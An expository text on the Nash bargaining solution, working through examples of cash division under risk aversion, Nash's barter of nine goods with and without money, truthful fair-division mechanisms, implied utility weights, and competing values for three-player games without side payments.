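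When Ruth and Omar divide 100 units of cash, Ruth's gain is the amount x she takes and Omar's is √(100 − x), so the Nash product is x√(100 − x). Its square, x²(100 − x), has its maximum at the same x and is easier to differentiate. The derivative of the square is 200x − 3x², which is zero at x = 200/3, so Ruth gets about 66.7 units and Omar about 33.3.

To see why they do not divide the cash equally, suppose that each has 50 units and Omar gives Ruth one of his. Her gain rises by 2 per cent. Omar loses 2 per cent of his cash but only about 1 per cent of his utility, so the product rises. Further transfers keep raising it until the two percentages are equal, which happens when Ruth has twice as much cash as Omar.

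Omar is risk-averse, meaning he would rather receive the average payoff of a gamble for certain than take the gamble. Ruth is risk-neutral. If both were risk-neutral, they would get 50 units each, so Omar's risk aversion reduces his share by about 16.7 units. Kıbrıs gets the same split in an example where the European Union and a candidate country negotiate a tariff, and notes that it illustrates a general result. Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved in 1981 that under Nash's rule a party does better when its opponent becomes more risk-averse.

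Greater bargaining power could make up for Omar's loss. If Ruth's bargaining weight is α and Omar's is 1 − α, her share of the cash is 200α/(1 + α), which is 50 when α is 1/3. Someone who sees only an equal division therefore cannot tell whether both people are risk-neutral and have equal power, or Omar is risk-averse and has twice Ruth's power.

Attitudes to risk affect this agreement even though each party receives a certain sum, which may seem odd. Volij and Winter add a second case, in which two people who both enjoy risk divide the same cash. Nash's rule has them toss a coin for all of it, no matter how much they enjoy risk. So attitudes to risk affect the agreement when it is certain but not when it is a gamble. One common explanation is that the risk lies in the negotiation, which might break down, but Volij and Winter note that Nash's model contains no probability of a breakdown.

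The square root in this example describes how Omar feels about gambles, and it also makes each extra unit of cash worth less to him than the last. Volij and Winter separate these two effects using a theory by the economist Menahem Yaari, in which people value money linearly and express their caution by giving less weight to the chances of good outcomes. Nash's rule then gives two risk-averse people half the cash each, however risk-averse they are. A cautious bargainer's loss in the standard model therefore depends on expected utility theory as well as on Nash's axioms.

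Even with expected utility, risk aversion can help a bargainer. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, studied bargains in which the agreements may be gambles. Suppose the lake is closed, Omar now likes the coast less than staying at home, and Ruth likes the mountains less than staying at home. Put each person's favourite holiday at 1, the other holiday at 0, and staying at home at 0.3. Both gain from a lottery between the two holidays, and the Nash product is largest when each has an even chance of getting their favourite. If Omar becomes more risk-averse, staying at home is worth more to him relative to the gamble, because it is certain. If its value rises to 0.5, the Nash point gives him a 60 per cent chance of the mountains. Risk aversion helps him here because he needs better odds before he will agree to the lottery.

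### What the product of two utilities means

The axioms single out the product, but it isn't clear from them what it measures. Rubinstein, Thomson and Safra (1992), in *On the Interpretation of the Nash Bargaining Solution and Its Extension*, therefore described the problem using a set of physical agreements, a disagreement event, and each party's preferences over lotteries among these, instead of utilities. They defined the solution as an agreement y that meets the following condition. If either party would rather insist on another agreement x, at some risk of no agreement, than accept y for certain, then the other party would rather insist on y at the same risk than accept x.

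An equal division of the cash fails this test. Suppose Ruth demands 60 units instead of 50. She will accept a risk of breakdown of up to 16.7 per cent, because a 5/6 chance of 60 is worth the same to her as a certain 50. Omar will accept a risk of at most 10.6 per cent to keep his 50 units instead of taking 40, because √40 is 89.4 per cent of √50. At a risk of 15 per cent, Ruth would hold out and Omar would give way.

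Suppose the split gives Ruth 66.7 units and Omar 33.3. If Omar demanded 40 units, he would accept up to an 8.7 per cent chance of breakdown to get them. Ruth would accept up to a 10 per cent chance to keep her 66.7 units rather than settle for 60, so she can refuse his demand at any risk he is willing to take. Likewise, if either of them made any other demand, the other could refuse it at any risk the first was willing to take.

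A short calculation connects this test to the product. Set both utilities to zero at disagreement, and let p be the probability that the talks do not break down. The first party will insist on x if p·u₁(x) is greater than u₁(y), so p must be above u₁(y)/u₁(x). The second party will insist on y if p·u₂(y) is at least u₂(x), so p must be at least u₂(x)/u₂(y). For the second party to stand firm whenever the first does, u₁(y)/u₁(x) must be at least as large as u₂(x)/u₂(y). Rearranging gives

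u₁(y)·u₂(y) ≥ u₁(x)·u₂(x).

Under expected utility, the agreement that passes the test is the Nash point. The definition does not require expected utility, so Rubinstein and colleagues could also apply it to a family of other preferences. The definition also explains why the cautious party gets less cash, since that party is less willing to risk a breakdown.

One objection to Nash's model is its welfarism, meaning that it ignores everything except utilities. Rubinstein and colleagues only partly meet this objection, because their model records what each agreement is but their solution still depends only on the parties' preferences. De Clippel also finds their version of symmetry hard to interpret, and sees it as a first step back to a theory based on utilities alone.

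de Clippel instead restated Nash's axioms for physical goods and added a condition that preferences over unavailable outcomes must not affect the agreement. Suppose Ruth can have a bicycle while Omar gets nothing, or Omar can have a piano while Ruth gets nothing, and they can also use a lottery. Each simply wants the highest possible chance of their own prize. Preferences over other goods do not count, so the axioms require an even lottery, however much either of them likes the prize. From simple cases like this, the axioms lead to Nash's rule for every problem. In this version, the reliance on utilities is a consequence of the axioms, and someone who objects to it can look for the axiom to reject.

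Bastianello and LiCalzi instead interpret the product as the probability that both parties accept an agreement proposed by a mediator who cannot impose it. If Ruth has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a proposal and Omar has a 40 per cent chance, the probability that both accept is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. A proposal with chances of 60 and 70 per cent is better, at 0.42. The mediator chooses the proposal with the highest product, and needs to know only how each party ranks the agreements and how likely each is to accept them. But the two decisions must be independent. If Ruth and Omar tend to be stubborn on the same days, multiplying their separate chances gives the wrong probability.

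## The same bargain with and without money

Nash ended his 1950 paper with an example in which two people, Bill and Jack, can swap goods but have no money. He then added money to the example, which changes how much each gains and who ends up with one of the goods.

### Nine goods and no money

| Good | Owner | Worth to Bill | Worth to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
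| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

Bill and Jack each value a bundle at the sum of its goods' values. Without a trade, Bill's goods are worth 12 to him and Jack's are worth 6 to him, so the disagreement point is (12, 6).

There are 512 ways to distribute the nine goods, and most of them are wasteful. The efficient ones give Jack the goods that cost Bill least for each unit Jack gains, starting with the book and ending with the pen. These are the corners of the frontier around the part where both gain:

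| Jack ends up with | Bill's gain | Jack's gain | Total gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 20 | −2 | 18 | – |
| Book, whip, bat, hat | 14 | 4 | 18 | 56 |
| The same and the ball | 12 | 5 | 17 | 60 |
| The same and the knife | 6 | 7 | 13 | 42 |
| Everything but the pen | −2 | 9 | 7 | – |

The Nash point is (12, 5), a utility gain of 12 for Bill and 5 for Jack. Bill gives Jack the book, whip, ball and bat, and Jack gives Bill the pen, toy and knife. *Bargaining games* (Huynh, 2016) finds the same deal by computer, with final utilities of 24 for Bill and 11 for Jack.

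In this deal, Bill gives Jack the ball even though it is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack. If Bill kept it, he would gain 14 and Jack would gain 4. Giving it up lowers Bill's gain by a seventh and raises Jack's by a quarter, so the product of their gains rises. A lottery for the ball would be no better. If Jack gets it with probability q, the product is (14 − 2q)(4 + q) = 56 + 6q − 2q², which rises as q goes from 0 to 1.

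### The same goods with money

For the version with money, Nash measured each good by its money equivalent, the sum its owner would find just as desirable. So suppose the numbers in the table are sums of money and both parties value money linearly.

Each good should now go to whoever values it more. The nine goods are then worth 36 in total, compared with 18 before any trade, so the total gain is 18. The frontier is a straight line of slope −1, and Nash's rule gives each of them a gain of 9. They could reach this by making the trade in the second row of the frontier table and having Bill pay Jack 5. The whip, bat and hat are worth the same to both, so who has them doesn't affect the total gain. If Bill kept the whip and the bat, he would pay 9 instead.

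Money adds only one unit to the total gain, because Bill now keeps the ball, but it changes the division much more. Jack's gain rises from 5 to 9 and Bill's falls from 12 to 9, so Bill would prefer that they had no money. Without money, the next way to give Jack more was to let him keep the knife, which would have taken three units from Bill for each unit Jack gained. With money, Bill loses only one unit for each unit Jack gains, so Nash's rule gives Jack more.

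Bill also needs at least 5 units of cash to reach the equal split. With only 2, he would keep the ball and pay Jack both units, for a gain of 12 to himself and 6 to Jack.

As with the holidays, multiplying all of Jack's numbers by ten leaves the barter deal unchanged. But if the new numbers are sums Jack would pay, he should buy all five of Bill's goods. They are worth 100 to Jack and 12 to Bill, so at a total price of 56, Jack and Bill each gain 44.

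### When the decision depends on the division

With money, Bill and Jack can first decide who should have each good and then argue about the payment. Without it, they have to settle both questions at once, because one can compensate the other only with goods.

This means that a change in circumstances can help one party and hurt the other. Gugl and Leroux turn Bill and Jack into siblings who share the nine goods, and have the parents replace the whip and the knife with a bucket and a shovel. If neither child gets anything without an agreement, Nash's rule first gives them the same bundles as in the barter deal, worth 24 to Bill and 11 to Jack. Suppose the bucket is worth 8 to Bill and 1 to Jack, and the shovel is worth 1 to each. After the replacement, the largest product gives Bill 26 and Jack 10. Jack loses even though the highest total value the children could get from the goods has risen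 from 36 to 37. If they could pay each other, both would go from 18 to 18.5.

A similar problem affects the Coase theorem, which economists draw from a 1960 article by Ronald Coase about harms such as pollution. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, found dozens of conflicting statements of the theorem and separated two claims within it. The first is that rational parties who can bargain without cost will reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the legal rights. The second, stronger claim is that they will reach the same efficient outcome whoever holds them. According to Medema, the second claim also requires a condition on preferences much like the one for transferable utility, and parties whose wealth doesn't limit what they can offer.

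The example of Bill and Jack shows that the second claim fails without money. In a variant that Huynh considers, Bill owns the pen and the toy from the start, so the disagreement point is (26, 4). The Nash point is now a swap of Bill's book for Jack's knife, plus a coin toss that decides whether Jack also gets the whip. Each gains 3. Bill keeps the ball, which Jack received under the original ownership. Both outcomes are efficient, so the first claim still holds. With money, Bill would have kept the ball in either case.

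The same reasoning applies to divorce law. Suppose marriage is worth 10 to Ruth and 4 to Omar, and divorce would be worth 6 to Ruth and 7 to Omar. If they can pay each other, they stay married under any law. If the law lets either spouse leave alone, Ruth can pay Omar 3.5 to stay. If it requires both to consent, Omar would pay at most 3 for a divorce that would leave Ruth 4 worse off. If they cannot pay each other, Omar leaves when either spouse may leave alone and has to stay when both must consent.

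The Becker–Coase theorem is the prediction that such laws do not affect divorce rates. Chiappori, Iyigun and Weiss (2015), in *The Becker-Coase Theorem Reconsidered*, showed that it requires transferable utility both during the marriage and after a divorce. The rate at which each spouse would trade shared goods for private ones must also be the same in both states. This is a demanding condition, since a couple who divorce usually stop sharing a home. *Detrimental externalities, pollution rights, and the 'Coase theorem'* shows that when a polluter and its victim trade pollution rights in a market at a given price, the amount of pollution does not depend on who starts with the rights if money has a constant marginal utility and the two have "parallel" preferences for it.

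### What can stand in for money

Some deals with a large total gain fail because nobody can compensate the loser. The pen is worth 9 units more to Bill than to Jack, but if it were the only thing up for trade, Jack would refuse to give it away.

The usual remedy is to bundle several issues. If Bill trades the book for Jack's pen, he gains 8 and Jack gains 3, although either transfer alone would hurt the person giving something up. Bundling works only if each party controls something the other wants and both issues are open at the same time. Two government departments might each need a concession from the other but never make the trade, because different ministers negotiate the two questions in different years.

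Bill can also compensate Jack with goods. The whip and the bat are worth as much to Jack as to Bill, so no value is lost when Bill hands them over. After those, he has to use the ball, which is worth only half as much to Jack as to Bill. If Bill had three more whips, he could keep the ball, give Jack two of the extra whips and toss a coin for the third. Both would then gain 9, as they do with money.

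The coin toss in that deal lets Bill give Jack the equivalent of half a whip, a finer adjustment than whole goods allow. But a lottery cannot improve the rate of exchange. Giving Jack a one-in-two chance of the ball lowers Bill's expected utility by 1 and raises Jack's by 0.5, the same ratio as giving him the ball outright. The loser of a lottery may also refuse to honour the result.

If the lake is closed, Ruth and Omar could take turns instead of tossing a coin, going to the coast one year and to the mountains the next. Their average gains are 6 and 5, the same as from tossing a coin each year, and neither gets their less preferred trip two years in a row. Taking turns can be better than a coin if one of them is less patient. Suppose Ruth counts a gain next year at half its value, while Omar counts both years equally. Going to the coast first gives Ruth 10 + 1 = 11, and going to the mountains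 first gives her 2 + 5 = 7. Omar gets 10 either way, so they should start with the coast.

The drawback of taking turns is that Omar has to trust Ruth. After her week at the coast, she would rather not go to the mountains, and only a binding promise or the prospect of later holidays gives her a reason to go. Taking turns also cannot help with a decision that a couple makes only once, such as whether to have a child.

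### Lying about what things are worth

So far, Bill and Jack have known each other's values. Suppose instead that a mediator asks each of them for his values and applies Nash's rule to the answers. In the version where they share the nine goods and get nothing without an agreement, Bill's bundle is worth 24 to him if both are honest. If he claims that the ball is worth 5 to him instead of 2, the division with the largest product of reported values also gives him the ball, and his bundle is actually worth 26 to him.

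Nash's rule can reward lying even when the two can pay each other. In the original trade with money, Bill could claim that the pen is worth 6 to him instead of 10. The reported total gain would fall from 18 to 14, and he would get half of that plus the 4 units he had hidden, or 11 instead of 9. But payments also make possible rules under which lying doesn't help. For example, a mediator could sell the ball to whoever reports the higher value, at a price equal to the other's report, and keep the proceeds. Bill's report then affects whether he gets the ball but not the price, so he can do no better than tell the truth.

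*Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003) recounts a 1979 result by Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian about two parties who divide a single good by Nash's rule and both misreport their preferences. If they may only claim to be risk-averse or risk-neutral, each does best to claim risk neutrality, whatever the other claims, so they get equal shares.

To see why, suppose Ruth and Omar are again dividing the 100 units of cash. Ruth reports the utility xᵃ for an amount x, and Omar reports (100 − x)ᵇ for the rest, where neither a nor b may exceed 1. The product of the reported utilities, xᵃ(100 − x)ᵇ, is largest when Omar gets a share of b/(a + b). This share rises with b whatever Ruth reports, so Omar should report b = 1, and by the same argument Ruth should report a = 1. Omar's true b is 1/2, so lying gets him 50 units instead of 33.3. Ruth's true a is already 1, so she cannot gain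 by lying. When both parties report strategically, their attitudes to risk have no effect on the division, even though the rule was supposed to take account of them.

Gómez objects that someone willing to lie has no reason to stop at claiming risk neutrality, at least when no arbitrator limits what they may claim. His version lets the parties claim to enjoy risk, and if the feasible set their claims produce is not convex, a coin toss decides who gets everything. There is then no single best lie, and in an example with the same form as the cash division, any split that gives Omar between 25 and 50 units can be an equilibrium. Omar is indifferent between the split and the coin toss when he gets 25 units, and Ruth is indifferent when he gets 50.

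Whoever can commit to a report first has an advantage in this game. Nash's rule always gives each party at least half of the utility that party reports for getting everything. If it gave someone less, adding a small chance that they get everything would raise their utility by a larger percentage than it lowered the other party's, so the product of the two utilities would rise. If Ruth claims that 75 units are worth only half as much to her as all 100, any agreement under the rule must give her at least 75.

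With several goods, people can also lie about which goods they prefer. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) studies a game in which two parties can report any concave, increasing utilities, and a rule from a class that includes Nash's divides the goods based on those reports. The equilibria include some allocations that a market would produce if both parties had equal incomes and acted on their true preferences. So widespread lying need not lead to an absurd division, though Sobel's result does not rule out other equilibria.

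### Discarding goods to restore honesty

A mediator without money can still make a lie costly by withholding some of the goods. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, used this idea to design an honest rule for divisible goods that the parties hold in common. For two parties with equal claims, the rule has three steps:

1. Find the division with the largest product of reported values.
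2. For each party, work out what fraction of the value of all the goods the other party gets in this division.
3. Let each party keep that fraction of their own bundle, and discard the rest.

Suppose Bill and Jack share the nine goods and can divide each one, for instance by using it at different times. The split with the largest product gives Bill a bundle worth 24 to him and Jack one worth 11 to him. Each then discards part of his bundle. All nine goods would be worth 16 to Jack, so Bill keeps 11/16 of his bundle, which is worth 16.5. They would be worth 34 to Bill, so Jack keeps 24/34 of his, worth about 7.8. If Bill lies about the ball, his bundle is worth 26 before the discard, but Jack's is worth only 10. Bill then keeps 10/16 of 26, or 16.25, which is slightly less than he gets by telling the truth.

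Honesty is the best policy in every such case. If v_B(x) and v_J(x) are the values of a division x to Bill and Jack, and V_J is the value of all the goods to Jack, Bill ends up with

v_B(x) · v_J(x) / V_J.

Bill's report has no effect on V_J, so he wants the division that maximizes the product of his true value and Jack's reported value. The rule finds this division if he tells the truth. Cole and colleagues compare the discarded share to a payment. Bill can in effect choose any bundle by adjusting his report, but the rule discards a larger share of the bundle the more his choice lowers Jack's value.

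Cole and colleagues proved that each party keeps at least 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the value it would have had under Nash's rule, however many parties there are. For two parties with equal claims, the minimum is half. This follows from the property Ruth exploited above, because each party's bundle is worth at least half of everything to that party, so the other party keeps at least half.

For two parties, this guarantee is not very impressive, because cutting every good in half also gives each party at least half of their value under Nash's rule. Halving discards nothing and gives neither party a reason to lie. In the example, it gives Bill 17 and Jack 8, which is better for both than the rule with discards. Discarding does better when the parties want different things. If each party's bundle under Nash's rule were worth 90 per cent of all the goods to them, each would keep 90 per cent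 of that bundle and get 81 per cent of the value of all the goods, compared with 50 per cent from halving.

If a rule gives neither party a reason to lie, it cannot guarantee both of them more than three quarters of the value Nash's rule would give them. Suppose Ruth and Omar have different favourite goods, and each values their favourite at 1 and a large number of minor goods at 1 in total. Nash's rule gives each their favourite and half of the minor goods, for a value of 1.5. If Ruth pretends to value all the goods alike, Nash's rule gives her everything except Omar's favourite, which is truly worth 2 to her. A rule that guarantees a fraction r of the Nash value must give her about 2r when she pretends, since her report does not reveal which good is her favourite. To keep her honest, it must give her at least as much when she tells the truth. The same holds for Omar, but the two cannot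 both get more than 1.5, so r can be at most about 3/4.

An outsider must also enforce the discarding of goods. Once the reports are in, Bill and Jack would both like to divide the goods the mediator is about to discard, and if they expect to do so, they may no longer have a reason to report honestly. The rule also assumes that nobody owns the goods beforehand. In Huynh's variant, Bill starts with goods worth 26 to him and would refuse to pool them for a bundle worth 16.5.

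A mediator may therefore prefer to tolerate some lying. In *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation*, Bei, Tao and colleagues (2023) note that under the plain Nash rule a lie can at most double what a party gets from a set of divisible goods, and they extend this result to a cake whose parts differ. They also give a compromise rule for each c between 0 and 1, which limits the benefit of lying to a factor of 2^(1 − c) and leaves each party at least e^(−c) of their Nash value. When c is one half, a lie can raise a party's utility by at most about 41 per cent, and each party keeps at least about 61 per cent of their Nash value.

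Honesty is harder to obtain when the goods are indivisible. One measure of fairness is a party's maximin share, the most value they could secure by sorting the goods into two bundles and receiving the one they like less. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation* (2026) recounts a result about rules that give neither party a reason to lie, hand out every good and use no lotteries. The fraction of this share that such a rule can guarantee to both parties shrinks towards zero as the number of goods grows. The best such rule does about as well as letting one party pick a single good and giving the other the rest. Lotteries allow a much better guarantee. *On the Limitations of Truthful Maximin Share Approximation* (2026) puts the best possible guarantee for two risk-neutral parties at two thirds of the share, if the rule may use lotteries and discard goods.

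The value lost without money also depends on how strictly we define honesty. *Truthful Fair Division under Stochastic Valuations* (Halpern, 2026) measures how much of the highest possible total value a rule without money can achieve on average when the goods are indivisible and their values to the parties are random. If telling the truth must be best whatever the other party reports, the most a rule can guarantee for two parties is about 85 per cent. If it only has to be best on average against another party who is also honest, and the values are independent draws from the same distribution, a rule can come as close to 100 per cent as we like.

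## The exchange rate implied by the Nash point

Every Nash point implies an exchange rate between the two parties' utilities. In Bill and Jack's barter deal, which involved no money, the implied rate was 2.4 units of Bill's utility for one unit of Jack's. At that rate, the agreement produces the largest possible total gain and splits it equally, so neither would need to pay the other.

### Where the rate comes from

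Let g₁ and g₂ be the two gains at the Nash point. Suppose the parties move a short way along the Pareto frontier, so that the first gains a small amount s and the second loses a small amount t. The product becomes

(g₁ + s)(g₂ − t) = g₁g₂ + s·g₂ − t·g₁ − st.

For a small enough move, the last term is negligible. If s·g₂ were greater than t·g₁, the move would raise the product, and if it were smaller, a move in the other direction would raise it. Neither is possible at the maximum, so where the frontier is smooth

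t/s = g₂/g₁.

At the Nash point, the rate at which the parties can exchange utility along the frontier equals the ratio of their gains. Hart calls this the "equal angles" property in *Classical Cooperative Theory II*. On a graph, the frontier slopes down at the Nash point as steeply as the line from the disagreement point to the Nash point slopes up.

Multiplying the first party's utility by λ₁ = 1/g₁ and the second party's by λ₂ = 1/g₂ makes both weighted gains at the Nash point equal to 1. The Nash point also has the largest weighted sum of utilities in the feasible set, by the second step of Nash's proof, which uses the same rescaling. These multipliers are the implied weights, and only their ratio matters.

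Conversely, suppose that an agreement maximizes a weighted sum of the two parties' gains, with positive weights that make both weighted gains equal to w at that agreement. At any other agreement the weighted gains add up to at most 2w, so their product is at most w². The first agreement is therefore the Nash point.

When Ruth and Omar divided the 100 units of cash, Ruth's gain was 66.7 and Omar's was √33.3, or about 5.77. At that point, one more unit of cash adds about 0.087 to Omar's utility, so raising his utility by one unit at that rate would reduce Ruth's gain by about 11.5. Omar's gain multiplied by this exchange rate is 66.7, the same as Ruth's.

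### The rate in the barter deal

Bill gained 12 and Jack gained 5, so the implied weights are 5 for Bill and 12 for Jack. The weighted sum is largest when Bill gets every good he values more than 2.4 times as much as Jack does. These are the pen (ten times), the box and the toy (four times) and the knife (three times). Jack gets the ball, which Bill values only twice as much as Jack does, along with the book, whip, bat and hat. This allocation is the barter deal, and both weighted gains are 60.

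At any other rate, an equal split would require a payment. In this table, the goods go wherever they are worth more at the given rate, and all amounts are in Bill's units:

| Worth of one of Jack's units | Bill's gain from the goods | Jack's gain from the goods | Equal share | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 14 | 6 | 10 | Bill pays 4 |
| 2.4 | 12 | 12 | 12 | None |
| 2.8 | 12 | 14 | 13 | Jack pays 1 |
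| 3.5 | 6 | 24.5 | 15.25 | Jack pays 9.25 |

Every rate between 2 and 3 gives the same goods to the same people, because the deal is at a corner of the frontier, but only a rate of 2.4 also makes the shares equal. When Bill and Jack had real money, the rate was fixed at 1 and Bill had to pay Jack, whereas without money the rate adjusts until no payment is needed. Kohlberg and Neyman compare this to how market prices adjust until supply equals demand.

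### Shapley's method for larger groups

Lloyd Shapley's *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (1969) turned this idea into a definition for any number of parties. It builds on the Shapley value, his 1953 rule for dividing a total when utility is transferable. If the players entered a room in random order and each received whatever their arrival added to the total that those present could achieve, a player's Shapley value would be the average of what they received over all possible orders. For two players, it gives each their disagreement utility plus half the surplus.

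The lambda-transfer method extends the rule to players who cannot pay each other:

1. Choose a weight for each player.
2. For every coalition, find the largest weighted sum of utilities that its members can achieve.
3. Treat these sums as a TU game and calculate its Shapley value.
4. Divide each player's share by that player's weight. If the players can reach the resulting utilities without payments, the result is a solution. If not, try other weights.

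With two players, step 3 splits the weighted surplus equally, so only the Nash point passes step 4. Myerson points out in *Fictitious-Transfer Solutions in Cooperative Game Theory* that the same method can extend any rule for TU games to games without payments. He sees this as justifying von Neumann and Morgenstern's decision to study transferable utility first.

In *An Axiomatization of the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, Aumann (1983) derived Shapley's solution from axioms that combine those for the Shapley value with Nash's. Under one of these axioms, an agreement that is a reasonable compromise in each of two situations must remain reasonable if the parties have to settle before a coin toss decides which situation they will face. The exception is when they can use the uncertainty to make everyone better off.

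With this axiom, Aumann could drop Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives, and the remaining axioms still lead to the Nash point for two parties. Aumann nevertheless found the dropped axiom convincing for group decisions, and told of a committee that chose one of three candidates to give a lecture. When Aumann remembered that one of the other two could not have come and suggested reopening the discussion, the other members, all eminent theorists, took it as a joke.

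The result requires a smooth frontier, which excludes both the lake and the barter deal. Aumann gives an example of what goes wrong at a corner. Two parties' gains can add up to at most 6, and the first party's gain plus twice the second's can be at most 8. The Nash point is the corner (4, 2). If the parties can also pay each other one for one, the largest total is still 6 and (4, 2) is still efficient, but the Nash point moves to (3, 3), although Aumann's axioms would require (4, 2) to remain a solution.

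### Why a third party makes it harder

Besides Shapley's solution, the Shapley value has two other well-known extensions to NTU games, one by John Harsanyi and one by Michael Maschler and Guillermo Owen. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, treats agreement with the Nash point for two parties as a minimum requirement for any such extension, and all three meet it. Their results can differ for three parties because any two parties may be able to act without the third, and each solution uses a different method to assess what those two can do.

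A game that goes back to Owen illustrates this. Ruth can earn 100 with Omar's help, but three quarters of any money she sends him is lost. Lena, a banker, can transfer the money without loss. No other pair can earn anything, and all three value money linearly.

| Solution | Ruth | Omar | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Harsanyi | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Maschler–Owen | 50 | 37.5 | 12.5 |

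Shapley's method gives Lena nothing because Ruth and Omar can reach a total of 100 without her if Ruth keeps it all. But they can't split the 100 equally without her.

Harsanyi's solution instead requires each pair to share equally, in weighted terms, what they can actually achieve. Without Lena, Ruth can send Omar 80, of which 20 arrives, so they have 20 each. With Lena there is another 60 to share, so each of the three gets 20 more. More generally, when nobody can earn anything alone, we add up each person's shares from the pairs, then raise or lower all three sums by the same amount until they add up to the total.

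The Maschler–Owen solution again has the players enter a room one at a time. If Ruth comes first, Omar second and Lena third, Ruth gets nothing, Omar gets the 25 that would reach him if Ruth sent everything, and Lena gets the 75 that would be lost without her. The numbers in the table are averages over all six orders.

*A Comparison of Non-Transferable Utility Values* (Hart, 2004) also uses a simple example to compare the three solutions. Kohlberg and Neyman note that the lambda-transfer method always gives one answer for two players but may give several for more. Aumann defended having several answers by comparing it to law, where more than one statute may apply to a case and judges may reasonably differ. That is little help to an arbitrator who has to name one outcome, but the problem does not arise with only two parties.

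If three parties can act only by unanimous consent, the single answer is again the agreement with the largest product of all three gains.

### The examples of Roth and Shafer

Roth (1980), in *Values for Games without Sidepayments*, argued that the solutions of Shapley and Harsanyi can both be highly counter-intuitive. In the best-known example, any two of three people can make a deal and leave the third with nothing. Ruth and Omar can get 50 each by dealing with each other. If either of them deals with Lena instead, Lena gets, say, 85 and the other person in the deal gets 15. The three together can only choose one of these deals or a lottery between them.

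Ruth and Omar both prefer the deal they can make with each other, and they do not need Lena for it, so it seems obvious that they should get 50 each. But at equal weights every pair has a total of 100, so Shapley's method treats the pairs alike and gives everyone 33.3. The three players can reach this with a lottery that picks Ruth and Omar's deal about 61 per cent of the time. The method in effect treats Lena's 85 as if she could share it with Ruth, which the rules of the game forbid.

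Wayne Shafer's examples, from the same year, involve trade. In a simple case of the same kind, Ruth owns 120 left gloves and Omar owns 120 right gloves. Both value only complete pairs, at 1 per pair. Lena owns nothing, but she wants the leather and values any glove at 1/2. Shapley's method gives Ruth and Omar 50 pairs each and Lena 20, although Ruth and Omar could have kept all 120. Lena gets a share because she would enjoy Ruth's left gloves more than Ruth does, and the method counts this as a gain the two could divide. But Lena has nothing to give Ruth in return. According to *Non Symmetric Cardinal Value Allocations*, the critical feature of Shafer's examples is that one trader can substitute one good for another more easily than the others can, as Lena can here.

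Aumann (1985) responded to both sets of examples in *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value*. Roth (1986) replied under the same title, and Aumann (1986) published a rejoinder, also under that title, in the same issue. One argument for an equal division in a game like Roth's, given in *Solutions to Exercises in Game Theory*, is that it better reflects the power of the different coalitions.

This argument has some force if Ruth cannot be sure that Omar will refuse Lena's offer. Suppose Lena offers Ruth 15. If Ruth refuses and Omar then accepts the same offer, Ruth gets nothing, so she should refuse only if she thinks the chance that Omar will also refuse is more than 30 per cent. If Lena could offer 45, that chance would have to be more than 90 per cent. An equal division is therefore plausible when Lena can offer nearly 50, but not when she can offer only 15. Shapley's method gives a third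 each in both cases.

Harsanyi's solution does depend on the size of Lena's offer. At equal weights, Ruth and Omar's deal gives them 50 each, and each pair with Lena gives both members 15. Ruth and Omar therefore have 65 each and Lena has 30. The total is 160, but only 100 is available, so each gives up 20, leaving 45, 45 and 10. If Lena could offer 45 instead of 15, the result would be 35, 35 and 30. In the glove example, Ruth and Lena cannot both gain from left gloves alone, so Lena gets nothing and the other two get 60 pairs each.

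Hart (1985), in *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets*, computed Harsanyi's solution for Roth's and Shafer's examples and concluded that the difficulties "disappear". They do in the gloves example, but only partly in Roth's, because Lena still gets 10 from two people who don't need her. The banker game also suggests that Shapley's method doesn't consistently favour the outsider, since it gives Lena too little there.

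In *Comments on Roth's Paper, "Values for Games without Side Payments"*, Harsanyi (1980) replied that cooperative solutions often have such difficulties, and that the best remedy is to model the bargaining itself. Hart and Mas-Colell later built such a model in *Bargaining and Value*. It leads to the Nash point when only unanimous agreements are possible, and to the Maschler–Owen solution in general.

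### Do the weights compare people?

The implied weights make one of Jack's units worth 2.4 of Bill's. This looks like a comparison of one person's utility with another's, which Nash's rule is supposed to do without. Hart (1994) writes in *Value Equivalence Theorems* that transferable utility implies that such comparisons are possible, and the lambda-transfer method involves calculating as if utility were transferable.

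The feasible set and the disagreement point determine the weights, so nobody has to supply them. Hart describes the weights as the rates at which the parties can efficiently exchange utility at the solution. If we multiply all of Jack's utilities by ten, his weight falls to a tenth of its previous value. Aumann also states his axioms using only the players' utilities, not the weights.

The weights cannot measure how strongly people feel, either. In the variant where Bill owns the pen and the toy from the start, he and Jack each gain 3. The implied rate is therefore 1 instead of 2.4, even though each of them likes every good just as much as before.

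The objection does succeed against using the weights to show that a deal is fair. It is circular to call the barter deal fair because Bill and Jack gain equally once we count Jack's units at 2.4, since we chose that rate to make their gains equal. The smaller a party's gain, the larger its weight, so the same defence would work for any Nash point, however little one party gets. Shapley regarded the weights as part of the solution and at least as important as the utilities. For an arbitrator, it is safer to treat them as exchange rates, which show how much one party would lose by conceding more to the other, but not who deserves a concession.

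### Cooperation without communication

A shared exchange rate also lets parties coordinate without talking. Once Bill and Jack know the rate of 2.4, each can decide separately which of his goods to give away, and their choices will produce the barter deal.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) applies this to an extreme case, in which the parties live in parts of a vast universe that can never affect each other. The underlying idea, which is speculative, is that an agent who reasons much as others do may treat its own choice as evidence of theirs. It may then have a reason to promote their goals, in the hope that they are promoting its own.

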